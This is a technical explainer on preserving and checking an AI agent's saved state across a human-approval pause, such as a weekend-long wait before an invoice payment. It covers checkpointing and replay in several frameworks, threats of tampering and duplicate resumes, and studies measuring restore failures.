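# Integrity of an AI Agent's Saved State While It Waits for Human Approval

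## What is saved when an agent stops for approval

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, acting through other software. The program sends a conversation to the model, which returns either text or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request, with named arguments, to an outside function or service. The program executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This loop repeats until the task ends. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to finish, including any pauses.

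Some tool calls have an effect, meaning a change outside the run, such as a payment or a sent email, and many developers want a person to approve these calls first. Under Anthropic's *Permission policies*, which govern agents on its servers, a developer can let a tool run automatically, make every call to it wait for approval, or leave the server to run, refuse or hold each call. A call that has to wait starts an approval pause, in which the run stops until a person answers, possibly much later and from another device. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers on its cloud platform, gives typical waits ranging from minutes, when a tool's own server needs more information from the user, to "months or years" for an approval inside a business process.

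A program can keep everything in memory while it waits for approval. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes such an arrangement, in which the program calls a function that shows the request to the user, and execution stays paused, indefinitely if necessary, until the function returns. But every waiting run takes up memory, and over a weekend the server may restart or an engineer may install a new version of the software. For waits longer than a process can reasonably stay alive, Anthropic advises developers to let the process exit and resume later from a session on disk. Everything the agent needs to continue, its saved state, then goes into a state store, which may be a database, a file system or a token that the client holds. When the answer comes, another process reads the state back. Until then, other people and programs may be able to access it.

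### One pause, from Friday to Monday

For example, an agent handles incoming invoices for a small company. By Friday at 17:00, it has read invoice 2291 from a supplier, Harlow Print, and matched it to a purchase order. The model proposes a tool call, `pay_invoice`, with the vendor's name, the invoice number, the amount of $4,200 and Harlow Print's bank account, which ends in 0417. A payment of that size needs approval from the finance manager, Ruth Keller, who has gone home. She answers from her phone on Monday at 09:00, 64 hours later.

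On Friday the program holds the call back and writes a checkpoint, a stored record of the run's state from which the run can continue. In LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents, the developer places a function named `interrupt` at this point. According to LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, the framework then suspends execution, saves the state, passes the question to the surrounding application and waits indefinitely. The Eino framework works similarly. CloudWeGo's *Eino ADK* explains that the framework's runner stops execution at once, then stores the original input, the conversation history and the details of the interruption under a checkpoint ID.

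When an agent stops for approval, the application gets back a deliberately incomplete result. According to OpenAI's *Results and state*, an interrupted run returns a list of tool calls that need a decision and a snapshot to resume from, but may not return a final answer. OpenAI also tells developers to treat the approval as a pause in the same run rather than a new turn of conversation. Keller's "yes" on Monday therefore answers one stored question, so the model does not have to work out what she was agreeing to.

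The application next notifies the approver, by email or on her phone, and shows her the pending call in some form. When she answers, the application resumes the run by calling the framework's resume function with the saved run's identifier and her answer. A different process from the one that asked for approval can make this call. CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework* has the caller supply the checkpoint ID and a second ID for the exact point of interruption. The request that paused the run and the one that resumes it can reach different servers as long as both share a state store.

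Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and its hosted service both let a session stop at a tool call and continue after an answer. In Claude Code, a developer's script can answer a proposed tool call with "defer". The process then ends, the pending call stays in the session's transcript on disk, and the calling program receives the call's identifier, name and input. When the session resumes, the same call comes up again, and the script can then allow it. There is no time limit on resuming, but a clean-up routine deletes the session after 30 days by default. On the hosted service, according to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the session emits the tool call, goes idle with the reason `requires_action`, and runs again once the client has answered every blocking call.

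Finally, the program executes `pay_invoice`, the bank moves the money, and the program adds the result to the conversation. A resumed run may restart from an earlier line than the one where it stopped. LangGraph, for example, restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, so any code before the approval request runs again. If Friday's step had emailed Harlow Print a promise of payment before asking for approval, resuming on Monday would send that email again.

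### The contents of the saved state

| Part | In the invoice run | Where it usually lives |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The invoice text, the purchase order, the model's replies, earlier tool results | A checkpoint in a database, or a transcript file |
| Plan | The steps still to do: pay, file the invoice, write to the supplier | The same checkpoint, as text or as separate fields |
| Pending tool call | `pay_invoice` with vendor, invoice number, amount and account | The checkpoint, with a copy in the notice to the approver |
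| Position | The step that stopped and the question that awaits an answer | The checkpoint, under an identifier for the run |
| Memory | Harlow Print's usual payment terms, learned in earlier runs | A separate store that many runs share |
| Files | The PDF of the invoice, a spreadsheet of open bills | The disk of the agent's working environment, or a snapshot of it |
| Credentials | The access token for the payment service | A secrets manager or the server's configuration; in careless designs, the checkpoint |

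Products divide these parts differently. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a checkpoint covers the state of every executor (a component that performs one kind of step), the messages on their way to the next step, pending requests and responses, and shared values. Microsoft provides storage for checkpoints in process memory, on local disk and in its Cosmos DB database. Process memory is unsuitable for the invoice because every checkpoint in it disappears when the process restarts, as LangChain warns of LangGraph's equivalent.

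LangChain also separates the checkpoints of a single thread, LangGraph's name for one continuing line of work, from a longer-term store of facts and preferences that all threads can use. The invoice run's checkpoint may stay unchanged all weekend while other runs write to the shared store, so the agent that resumes on Monday can combine Friday's conversation with what was stored on Sunday. When a session goes idle, Anthropic's hosted service takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, the isolated computer it works in, including its files and installed packages.

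The table does not include Harlow Print's entry in the vendor database, the invoice's status in the accounts or the balance at the bank. These are outside the recovery boundary, which separates what a checkpoint restores from what it leaves as it is.

### Four requirements

Monday's payment is the right one only if four things hold:

1. **The state is unaltered.** The program reads on Monday what it wrote on Friday, including the account ending in 0417.
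2. **The state still fits the world.** Harlow Print still uses that account, the invoice is still unpaid, and the agent still has authority to pay it.
3. **The approval covers exactly this action.** Keller agreed to $4,200, to this vendor, at this account, and the program executes that call and no other.
4. **The approval produces one effect.** The bank makes one payment, even if the answer arrives twice or a server fails halfway.

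Meeting one of these requirements does little to meet the others. An exact copy of the state saved on Friday can be out of date by Monday, and current bank details don't help if the approver never saw them.

CloudWeGo's demonstration of Eino shows that an approval may not cover everything the agent reports doing. A user asks an agent to book a ticket to Beijing for a passenger named Martin on 1 December 2025. The booking tool has fields for a place, a name and a phone number but none for a date, so the prompt that the user approves with a "Y" contains no date either. The agent still reports a successful booking for 1 December. This is harmless in a toy program whose tool always returns "success".

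The number of approvals used can also differ from the number of effects. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a formal specification and test of how five agent frameworks resume, notes that a system can accept one human approval twice and still produce only one effect, because it serves the second request from its records. If the effect is a payment, the correct amount is paid but the approval trail is wrong. An auditor tracing each payment to the decision that authorized it needs an accurate trail as well as a correct payment.

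### Who or what can break them

Anyone who can write to the state store can change the pending call. Microsoft calls checkpoint storage "a trust boundary" and tells developers never to load checkpoints from sources that someone may have tampered with. If someone replaces the account number on Saturday, and the program does not compare what it reads with what it wrote, it will pay the new account with Keller's approval attached. Khan found that only one of the five frameworks, AutoGen AgentChat, rejected tampered state with a clear error. A colleague fixing a typo can also change the state by using LangChain's function for editing it, which adds a new checkpoint with the changed values and leaves the original in place. Microsoft extends the concern to stored chat history and to the services that supply an agent with context, since the model reads text from both.

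A caller of the resume function can supply an answer that the approver never gave, because the identifier of a paused run shows which run to continue but not who is calling. In Cloudflare's sample code for approving expenses, the caller passes in the approver's name as an argument, and the sample's "Approve" button passes the word "admin". Anthropic's example for its hosted service loops through all pending calls and allows each one. Both are illustrations, and a developer would be expected to add a check of the caller's identity and right to approve before accepting the answer. LangChain goes further for companies that keep approvals in a separate system, saying that the program should treat the resume value only as a sign that the operator has come back and look up the decision in that system.

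An honest caller can cause damage by sending the same answer twice. Keller's phone may resend her answer after a poor connection, and two servers may each pick up a copy. In Khan's tests, a repeated answer was harmless if it arrived after the first had finished. But when several processes resumed the same pause at once, all of them performed the gated action in 36 of 40 test configurations. If two servers did this with the invoice, it would be paid twice, for a total of $8,400.

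Outside services change while the run is paused. Harlow Print may switch banks on Saturday, or someone in accounts may pay the invoice by hand on Monday at 08:30. LangChain advises developers to reread prices, inventory and policy after a long interruption, before making any change. The agent will also have no record of the payment if the bank accepts it but the confirmation never arrives.

A rollback button lets a user return a run to an earlier checkpoint. The rewind menu in Claude Code restores the conversation, the code or both, but Anthropic says it cannot undo some changes, such as those that shell commands make to files. LangGraph can replay a run from an earlier checkpoint, which repeats the later steps, including outside requests, and asks for approval again. Suppose that on Monday afternoon a colleague returns the invoice run to its state at 17:00 on Friday. The $4,200 has already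 left the account, but the restored conversation has no record of the payment, and Keller receives a second request that looks just like the first.

Ordinary crashes can cause an agent to repeat work or lose it, without anyone's involvement. If a step in LangGraph performs its effect and then crashes before the framework records the step as complete, a retry can repeat the effect. If a crash occurs before a new thread's first checkpoint reaches storage, the thread is indistinguishable from one that never started, and nobody asks Keller for approval. Khan forcibly killed a process running LangGraph 1.2.9 and found that the framework repeated work it had already recorded, although it did not do so after a normal interruption. CrewAI, another framework, repeated completed steps that had outside effects, contrary to its documentation.

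### Why an immediate answer is easier

If Keller had been at her desk on Friday, the program could have asked her directly. Anthropic's example of a live prompt prints the tool's name and arguments in the terminal, waits for a "y" and treats anything else as a refusal. The arguments stay in the memory of the process that will use them, so the state store holds no pending call for anyone to edit. The answer goes only to the function waiting for it, which returns once. The wait lasts only seconds, so the supplier is unlikely to change banks during it. If the process crashes before she answers, the question and the pending call are both lost, and no money moves.

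Some problems remain even with a live prompt. Keller can still misread the amount. The developer's function can still change the arguments after she agrees. Anthropic allows this deliberately, for instance so that the function can confine a command to a safe directory, and the model is not told about the change. A crash during the payment is also as hard to handle on Friday as on Monday.

But most of the protection comes from one process staying alive between the question and the answer, and that process ends on Friday evening. On Monday a new process starts, perhaps with newer code, and must confirm from saved records alone that the call is the same, that the answer came from Keller, and that the answer hasn't already been used. Durable execution, which records a workflow's history so that it can continue after a crash or a long wait, can return the run to the right step, but the program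 must still check again whether Harlow Print uses the same bank as it did on Friday.

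## Deciding what the saved state must cover

Because a new process takes over on Monday, the developer has to decide in advance where to put the recovery boundary. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 agent systems and found the boundary around either the framework's own records, the files the agent works on, or the whole computer it works in.

### Three recovery boundaries

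LangGraph and CrewAI save the framework's records. LangGraph executes all the steps due at a given moment as one super-step, then writes a checkpoint. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, a checkpoint contains the run's values, such as messages and intermediate results, along with the names of the steps to execute next and any open interrupts. It does not include files the agent has edited or programs it has started. The agent will still have the invoice PDF on Monday only if the developer copied its contents into the run's values or kept the disk.

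The developer also chooses when LangGraph writes checkpoints. In `exit` mode it writes only when the run finishes, fails or stops for a person. This saves the state when the run pauses for Keller, but a server crash earlier on Friday would lose the work done up to then. In `async` mode it writes while the next step executes, with a small risk that a crash loses a checkpoint. In `sync` mode it finishes writing before the next step starts. In any mode, the application should confirm that the checkpoint is in storage before it notifies Keller, or she may approve a run that no longer exists.

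CrewAI coordinates several agents on a list of tasks. Its checkpoints include the agents' configuration and memory, each task's progress and the outputs so far. By default, it writes a checkpoint whenever a task finishes. CrewAI describes these automatic writes as best-effort, meaning that if one fails, the framework logs the failure and the run continues. If a write requested by the developer's code fails, it raises an error, which makes this kind of write the better choice before an approval pause.

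CrewAI also loses some code when it restores a run. A guardrail is a check on a task's output, and CrewAI doesn't save guardrails that the developer wrote as functions. It warns about this when it writes the checkpoint, but those guardrails don't run after a restore. If one of them stopped the invoice agent from paying more than the purchase order allows, that check would no longer apply on Monday.

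Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, and Cline, a coding agent, each save a project's files in a shadow Git repository, a version history separate from the project's own. Cline takes a snapshot after every file edit or command, according to its *Checkpoints*. Hermes takes one before it writes a file or runs a command that it recognizes as destructive, at most once per directory in each turn of conversation. Neither agent's snapshots cover running programs, installed software or files outside the project.

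Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* lists further gaps. Hermes skips files larger than 10 MB and doesn't capture uncommitted work in a repository nested inside the project. If the agent's terminal runs in a container, Hermes doesn't checkpoint the files there. Checkpoints are off by default. When a user turns them on, a clean-up routine deletes the history of any project untouched for seven days, so if an approver takes ten days to answer, there may be no file history left to restore.

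Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, comes closer to what an approval pause needs. According to Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*, the agent saves the project files, the conversation and the tool call it was about to execute, and proposes the same call again when it restores them. This feature is also off by default.

The broadest option is to save a whole sandbox or virtual machine. E2B, which runs cloud sandboxes for agents, lets developers save a sandbox at any point, including its files, memory and running programs. According to E2B's *Sandbox persistence*, pausing takes about four seconds per gigabyte of memory and resuming takes about one second. E2B keeps paused sandboxes indefinitely, but network connections drop, so outside clients have to reconnect. A lighter option, described in E2B's *Filesystem-only snapshots*, saves only the files and reboots the sandbox when it resumes.

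E2B's *Sandbox snapshots* also describes snapshots that can each start any number of new sandboxes. These are useful for trying out alternatives, but every copy of the invoice agent would contain the same pending payment. Pausing is safer here because it restores only one sandbox. The saved state still doesn't include the bank or the vendor database, or the conversation if the program that manages it runs on another machine.

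An experiment by a different group shows how much recovery can suffer when the saved state covers too little. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) picked 50 command-line tasks that an agent had completed, interrupted each at a random point and tried several recovery methods. They tested each method twice, once by replaying the agent's recorded actions and once with a live model that could react to what it found.

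| What the researchers restored | Tasks solved, recorded actions | Tasks solved, live model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Nothing; the agent started again | 100% | 100% |

Restoring the files as well still failed on most tasks, because later commands relied on programs that were no longer running. A live model could sometimes repair the damage, but it could also make things worse, since an agent that notices something missing may try to fix it in ways that take it further from the original run. Starting again always worked, but took 1.55 to 1.81 times as long as usual. That is reasonable when the agent has only read an invoice, but not when it has already paid one, because a restart could repeat the payment.

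The main argument against saving everything is that it slows the agent down. In the same experiments, full checkpoints after every turn made runs take up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a machine. But an approval pause needs only one checkpoint, and a few seconds of saving add little to a 64-hour wait.

Developers can also design the agent so that nothing in memory matters. *TenonAgent* (2026), which describes a system for freeing the memory of idle sandboxes, sets out when a sandbox can be discarded and rebuilt between actions. The conversation and the record of progress must be stored outside the sandbox. Each action must run as a fresh process, and anything that later actions need must be in designated folders. The last action and every process it started must have ended, with their results recorded. If a run breaks any of these rules, for example by starting a server that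 it will need later, the system keeps the sandbox alive. The invoice agent can easily follow all the rules because it reads documents and calls outside services.

### Missing and mismatched state

Suppose a coding agent fixes a security hole in a file, tests the fixed version, writes "tests passed" in its conversation, and then pauses for permission to publish. The checkpoint covers the conversation but not the disk, and over the weekend the hosting service rebuilds the disk from a template. When the agent resumes on Monday, its conversation still includes "tests passed", but the fix is no longer on the disk. The fixed file is missing state, meaning state that the agent needs but the checkpoint did not save.

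Saving both the file and the conversation doesn't solve the problem if the program copies them at different moments. If it copies the file before the fix and the conversation after the test, both copies are genuine, but they don't match. The agent would still publish the vulnerable file because a different version passed the test. A digital signature on each copy wouldn't help, since nobody has altered either one.

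Users can create the same mismatch by choosing what to restore from a menu. Cline lets them restore the files, the conversation or both, and recommends restoring only the files when the discussion was productive but the code changes broke something. The old test result then stays in the conversation. Hermes returns the files to any checkpoint the user picks but undoes only one turn of conversation, so restoring files from several turns back leaves later messages in place. By default it also skips files that the user has edited by hand, which protects the user's work but can leave a combination of old and new files that never existed before.

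In *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), Chandy and Lamport compared this problem to photographing a sky full of migrating birds. The scene is too large for one photograph, so several photographers have to combine pictures taken at slightly different moments while the birds keep moving. In their simplest example, two processes pass a single token back and forth. If an observer records the first process while it holds the token, then records the channel between them just after the process sends it, the combined record shows two tokens. If the observer records the channel before the token is sent and the process afterwards, the record shows none. Money can be counted twice in the same way. If a record combines a company balance from before a payment with a supplier balance from after it, the $4,200 appears in both.

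A causally consistent snapshot avoids this because it never contains a result without its cause. *Safe to Resume?*, by Wu and colleagues, gives an exact condition. For every event that the snapshot reflects, it must also reflect all the earlier events that led to it, provided those events happened in a part that the snapshot covers. For example, a note that tests passed depends on the fix, so a snapshot of both conversation and files must contain the fixed file. A snapshot of the conversation alone still counts as consistent, even if it is useless without the file. The checkpoint must therefore also be complete, which means it covers every component that the next steps use.

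Chandy and Lamport needed an algorithm because they couldn't stop the processes they were recording. An agent waiting for approval has already stopped, so its state is easier to save. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training coding agents, gives a rule that also applies here: a saved point is usable only if the program copied the files after all the tool calls in that turn had finished and can recover the conversation through their results. At an approval pause, one call is deliberately unfinished. If the model proposed three calls and only `pay_invoice` needs approval, the program should let the other two finish, add their results to the conversation, and then save everything together under one identifier.

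*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also saves files and conversation together at each point where the model makes a decision. When the system returns to a checkpoint, it reads earlier results from its log instead of repeating the calls that produced them, so an email sent before the checkpoint isn't sent again. According to the paper, the system restores only one directory and can't undo network requests or calls to outside services.

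*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to cover outside services as well as the agent's sandbox. It passes requests to those services through an intermediary that records how to undo each change. For a database, the intermediary keeps the old values of every row the agent modifies. To go back, the system restores the sandbox and carries out the recorded reversals. It adds 1% to 3% to completion time on administration tasks. But the service has to offer an operation that reverses the change, and a company can't count on getting a completed payment back from a supplier by issuing a command. The undo record also doesn't address changes that other people make while the agent waits for approval.

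A complete and consistent snapshot may still be the wrong one to continue from. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) separates the ability to restore a version from the decision to use it. If the company's policy has ruled a version out, restoring it is a mistake even if the agent then repairs it successfully. For example, if someone rejects the invoice on Saturday, the program should keep Friday's checkpoint as a record but not continue from it.

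### How often a restored run goes wrong

*Safe to Resume?* also measures how often these problems occur. Its authors count five types of failure, starting with missing state and inconsistent state. The other three involve things outside the checkpoint's control:

- The outside world has changed. A saved list of people who may receive confidential documents still includes someone who has since left the company.
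- The replay diverges. Steps after the checkpoint run again with a different result, while an approval or test result from the earlier attempt remains in force.
- The agent forgets an effect. It obtains a new password from a cloud service and crashes before recording it. After the restore it requests another, and the first one stays active with nobody keeping track of it.

Wu and colleagues used 241 recorded tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs, and 106 from AgentBench, which includes database work and a simulated household. They ran all 347 on five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions. For each recorded task, or trace, they picked one checkpoint at random, restored it with the system's own mechanism and repeated the steps that followed. A team of AI agents worked out what each step depended on, listed possible failures and checked whether they occurred. The table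 shows how many of each system's 347 executions had at least one failure.

| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | Share of all 1,735 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent state | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 28.2% |
| Changed outside world | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 11.4% |
| Divergent replay | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 67.7% |
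| Forgotten effect | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 2.3% |

E2B had no missing or inconsistent state because it copies a sandbox's files and memory at the same moment. An agent that keeps its conversation outside the sandbox would not automatically get the same protection. LangGraph and CrewAI also scored zero for inconsistency, but only because they save their own records and no files. The unsaved files count as missing state instead. Hermes and Cline do save files, so they have to keep those files consistent with the conversation.

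The low figure for forgotten effects reflects the tasks more than the systems. Most of the tasks involved local files, databases or simulations, and few made lasting changes through an outside service. The invoice agent's job is to make such a change. When the same researchers tested payments, messages and similar actions, and forced a failure between each action and its record, nearly every case went wrong.

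The researchers point out that the table can't be used to rank the five systems, because each saves at different moments. For example, CrewAI has a zero for a changed outside world because its checkpoints were saved before the agent relied on any outside information. Such a checkpoint can't go out of date, but the agent has to redo the work. E2B has no automatic schedule, so the researchers took a snapshot after every tool call. A customer who saved less often could get different results. The researchers also ran LangGraph and CrewAI with their own general-purpose workflow, which a careful developer would adapt to the task.

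The percentages also don't give the odds that an agent paused over the weekend will fail when it resumes on Monday. The study rolled back to a random earlier point, whereas an agent paused for approval normally continues from its latest checkpoint and has fewer steps to repeat. The study also set a low bar for a "security failure", counting any difference that could change the outcome of the task. The finding on missing state applies most directly to approval pauses, because a file outside the saved boundary will be missing after a disk replacement just as it is after a rollback.

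### Deciding fact by fact

No boundary covers the bank, and a wide one may include a great deal that the payment doesn't need. It is more reliable to start from the next action and work backwards:

1. List every fact that the action relies on. Go through the arguments of the pending call and note where each came from and what could make it wrong. Include the rules that the program enforces, since a missing rule is easy to overlook.
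2. Find where each fact lives. It may be in the checkpoint, on the sandbox's disk, in a running program, in memory that many runs share, in the software itself or with an outside service.
3. Save the fact, pin its version or recheck it. Save what belongs to this run alone. Pin what others can change if the decision depended on a particular version. To do so, store a version number or a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the data that changes if the data change, and compare it on resuming. Recheck anything for which only Monday's value counts.

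For the invoice, the list might look like this:

| Fact behind the payment | Where it lives | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Harlow Print $4,200 for invoice 2291, to the account ending in 0417 | Pending tool call | Save it in the checkpoint |
| The invoice asks for that amount | PDF on the sandbox's disk | Save the file and pin its digest |
| The purchase order allows it | Purchasing system | Pin the order's version, and stop if it has changed |
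| Harlow Print still uses that account | Vendor database | Recheck |
| Nobody has paid the invoice | Accounts and the bank's records | Recheck just before paying |
| Harlow Print's usual payment terms | Memory that many runs share | Save the entry as the agent read it, then compare it with the current one |
| The agent may make this payment | Payment service | Recheck, with a new access token |
| A payment of this size needs Keller's approval | The program's code and settings | Pin the version, and confirm on resuming that the check is active |

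Some facts need to be both saved and looked up again. The program saves the account number that Keller saw and also looks up Harlow Print's current one. If the two differ, the program should stop and ask, because neither is safe to use without a new decision. Saved notes should also give exact dates and names, since a phrase such as "due next week" refers to a different week once Monday comes.

The list also shows what the agent can leave out of the saved state. The program that extracted text from the PDF has finished, and the agent can rebuild its spreadsheet of open bills from the accounts. With the PDF in permanent storage, the invoice run doesn't need a snapshot of the sandbox's memory, though a coding agent with a database server running in its sandbox would.

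### A restore test

A useful way to test a pause is to destroy everything outside the intended boundary before answering it. Developers often answer it after a few seconds, while the original process is still running, and that test can pass even if the checkpoint is empty. For the invoice agent, developers can run it against a test bank until it pauses, and record the pending call, the file digests and the list of completed steps. They can then delete the process and its sandbox, and resume on another machine that has access only to the state store and the test services.

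The comparison should come before the model does anything, because a live model may work around a missing file without reporting it. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, restores each saved state afresh, checks it against recorded tool outputs, database values and digests, and lets the model act only once those checks pass. If the software serving the model rejects the restored conversation, the benchmark reports this separately as a failure to recover. The invoice test also needs to cover such rejections, since the company may have switched models over the weekend.

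If everything matches, approve the payment and confirm that the test bank received exactly one, for $4,200, to the right account. Then repeat the test with a single fault each time:

- Remove the PDF, or replace it with an earlier version.
- Change Harlow Print's account in the test vendor database.
- Mark the invoice as paid.
- Resume with the approval check switched off in the program's settings.
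- Make the state store reject Friday's write.

In the first four cases, the program should stop before it calls `pay_invoice` and report which fact no longer holds. In the last case, Keller should never receive a request. If the payment goes through despite a fault, either the corresponding fact is missing from the list or the program doesn't check it.

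## Choosing how the run continues after the wait

Once Monday's process has the saved state, it must return to where the run stopped. It can either load a snapshot of the run's values and restart the unfinished step, or rerun the whole program from the start, using a recorded history in place of the work already done. Agent frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI use snapshots, while durable-execution engines such as Temporal and Azure Durable Functions replay a history. The choice affects which lines of code run twice and what happens if a developer updates the program over the weekend.

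### Restarting a step from a snapshot

A developer might divide the invoice run into four steps: `read_invoice`, `propose_payment`, `ask_approval` and `pay`. With snapshots, Monday goes like this:

1. The new process loads the latest checkpoint under the run's identifier and finds `ask_approval` unfinished.
2. It calls `ask_approval` from the first line, with the saved values.
3. When the code reaches the request for approval, the framework returns Keller's answer instead of pausing again.
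4. The step ends, the framework writes a new checkpoint, and `pay` begins.

LangGraph restarts the whole step because `interrupt`, according to LangChain, works by raising an exception, which programs normally use to report errors. The exception ends the step's function, so the framework can only call the function again. An answer in the LangChain forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* calls this behavior "the contract" and recommends moving work that should happen once into an earlier step. It also suggests storing a marker to show that the work is done. But a step that stops halfway hasn't returned anything for LangGraph to save, so the step would have to write the marker to its own store.

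The restart is most dangerous when a single step both calls the model and asks for approval. On Monday that step calls the model again, which may return a different amount or account. The framework then returns Keller's "yes" as the answer to a proposal she has never seen. Putting the model call in `propose_payment` prevents this, because its output is already in the checkpoint when `ask_approval` starts.

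A step that asks several questions has a similar weakness, because LangGraph matches stored answers to questions by position. Suppose a step asks Keller about the amount and then about a new bank account. If someone changes a limit and the code therefore skips the amount question when it reruns, LangGraph uses her answer about the amount to answer the question about the account. LangChain tells developers to keep the questions in the same order and never to skip one conditionally, but asking only one question per step is simpler.

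### Rebuilding the run from its history

Temporal, a durable-execution engine, divides a program into workflow code, which determines what happens next, and activities, which are functions that do outside work such as calling a model or a bank. A process called a worker executes the code. Whenever the workflow code schedules an activity or starts a timer, the worker sends a command to the Temporal service, which records the resulting events in a database.

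Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* follows a pizza order through a crash. The program measures the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and sends a bill. If the worker dies partway through, recovery works as follows:

1. The service finds that the worker hasn't finished its task in time (the default limit is 10 seconds) and schedules the task again.
2. A worker fetches the history and runs the workflow code from the first line, with the original input, which is in the first event.
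3. For each command that the code issues, the worker looks for a matching event. If the activity has already finished, the worker returns the recorded result and doesn't execute the activity.
4. Once the code passes the last recorded event, the worker sends commands for real again.

Azure Durable Functions uses the same technique for ordinary waits as well as crashes. According to Microsoft's *Durable orchestrations*, the framework can remove the workflow function from memory whenever it waits. When an event arrives, such as a person's answer, the framework reruns the function from the start. Even a sample function that only greets three cities leaves 16 entries in its history.

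The invoice run's history might look like this:

| Time | Event | Recorded content |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 16:57 | Run started | Invoice 2291 |
| Friday 16:58 | Documents read | Text of the invoice and the purchase order |
| Friday 16:59 | Model call finished | `pay_invoice`, $4,200, account ending in 0417 |
| Friday 17:00 | Notice sent | The question that Keller received |
| Monday 09:00 | Answer received | "Yes" from Keller |
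| Monday 09:00 | Payment scheduled | The same pending call |
| Monday 09:01 | Payment finished | The bank's confirmation number |

On Monday, the worker runs the program from the top, takes Friday's results from the history and reaches the wait, where it finds the answer. The code before the pause runs again, as it does in LangGraph, but the activities in it don't. Anything the developer wrote outside an activity runs again too. Replay can write the same log message several times, which is harmless, but it would also resend an email sent directly from workflow code.

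### Why replay needs predictable code

Replay works only if the workflow code is deterministic, which means that the same input always produces the same commands in the same order. In Temporal's walkthrough, a reporting program draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. On the first execution it draws 84, so the history contains a timer. On replay it draws 14, skips the timer and issues the command for the report. That command doesn't match the timer in the history, so replay can't continue.

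Microsoft's *Orchestrator function code constraints* lists less obvious causes, including the current time, random identifiers, network requests and environment variables (settings a program reads from the system it runs on). Suppose the invoice program reads its approval limit from an environment variable, and someone raises the limit from $1,000 to $5,000 on Saturday. On Monday, the replayed code would treat a $4,200 payment as needing no approval. It would try to pay at the point where the history contains a notice to Keller, and the engine would report a mismatch. Microsoft recommends passing the setting in as an input or reading it in an activity, so that replay uses Friday's value. The program can still look up the current limit in a new activity after replay, as with any other fact that may have changed.

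A mismatch stops the payment, but it can also leave the run stuck without anyone noticing, because Temporal treats the mismatch as a temporary fault and keeps retrying instead of failing the run. Keller has approved the invoice, Harlow Print is waiting for its money, and nobody has received a refusal. Developers therefore need an alert for mismatches. The run can continue once they correct the code and restart the workers.

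Temporal classes language model calls, database queries and web requests as non-deterministic operations. A model call therefore belongs in an activity, so that replay can reuse its recorded output. If the program called the model again on Monday with the same prompt, it could get a different payment, and Keller's approval would no longer match it. The model developer Mistral AI applies the same rule in its own workflow product. Snapshot frameworks can also record work within a step. LangChain advises developers to wrap each network call or file write in a "task", so that LangGraph can retrieve the saved result when it resumes.

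Like a snapshot framework, an engine can still repeat an effect if a crash occurs before it records the result. Khan notes that Temporal may execute an activity more than once, and that preventing a duplicate payment depends on an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the bank recognize a repeated request.

### Documented and measured behavior

Khan's *Resume Means Resume* compares what frameworks document with what they do. It starts from six properties that a developer needs to know about before putting a payment behind a pause:

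| Property | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from the last recorded state, or from an identical state rebuilt from the records. |
| Effect exactly-once | No effect happens twice on the same line of work, whatever pauses and crashes occur. |
| Fork determinism | If someone deliberately answers an old question again to try another outcome, the outcome follows the new answer. |
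| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to store state that breaks the program's declared format. |
| Consume-once | A pause accepts only one answer, and a stray repeat has no effect. |
| Recovery determinism | The same stored records always lead to the same choice of what to skip and what to repeat. |

Khan also requires that a resumed run can eventually finish. Otherwise a framework that refused every resume would pass all six.

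Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict when a second "yes" arrives for the same question. It may be a network retry, which should do nothing, or a request to try the run again, which should start a new branch. Khan proves that no system can handle both correctly unless the request includes something that shows which one it is.

To check that the properties are consistent, Khan wrote them in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave, and had a program explore every state the model could reach, up to 7.4 million in the largest version. To test real frameworks, Khan ran simple Python workflows on exact releases, with fixed values and no language model, so that results could change only with the software. Each workflow counted its effects, and many of the tests also kept a record in a separate database, because a framework's own state can look correct after an effect has happened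 twice. For the main comparison, Khan simulated crashes by raising an error inside the program, and in further tests killed the process at a chosen event. Neither method depended on chance timing.

The table sets the documentation for completed work against the results:

| Framework and version | Documented behavior | Measured behavior |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Successful steps don't run again | Completed steps stayed done after an approval pause but ran again after a crash |
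| CrewAI 1.15.2, checkpoints | Restoring skips completed work | Completed work ran again |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, waiting inside a step | Code before the wait runs again, so developers must make it safe to repeat | The code ran again |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | A run can stop and resume from saved files | After a crash in the middle of a step, the framework couldn't load its own file |

AutoGen AgentChat, the fifth framework, hands the saved state to the application to keep. Restoring the same state twice caused no additional effects.

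The LangGraph result contradicts LangChain's statement that on resuming "you don't re-run the successful nodes". Khan found the same repetition whether LangGraph kept its checkpoints in memory or in either of two databases. In one test, a program with two tasks saved its progress five times, and Khan killed it after a different save on each run. LangGraph recovered every time, but it repeated completed work when killed after any save except the last.

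A crash during the approval wait was safe in all three frameworks that Khan tested this way. The pending question was still there after the crash, earlier effects didn't happen again, and the approved action happened once. So restarting the server on Saturday shouldn't harm the invoice run. The risky moments are on Friday, before the run pauses, and on Monday, after Keller answers.

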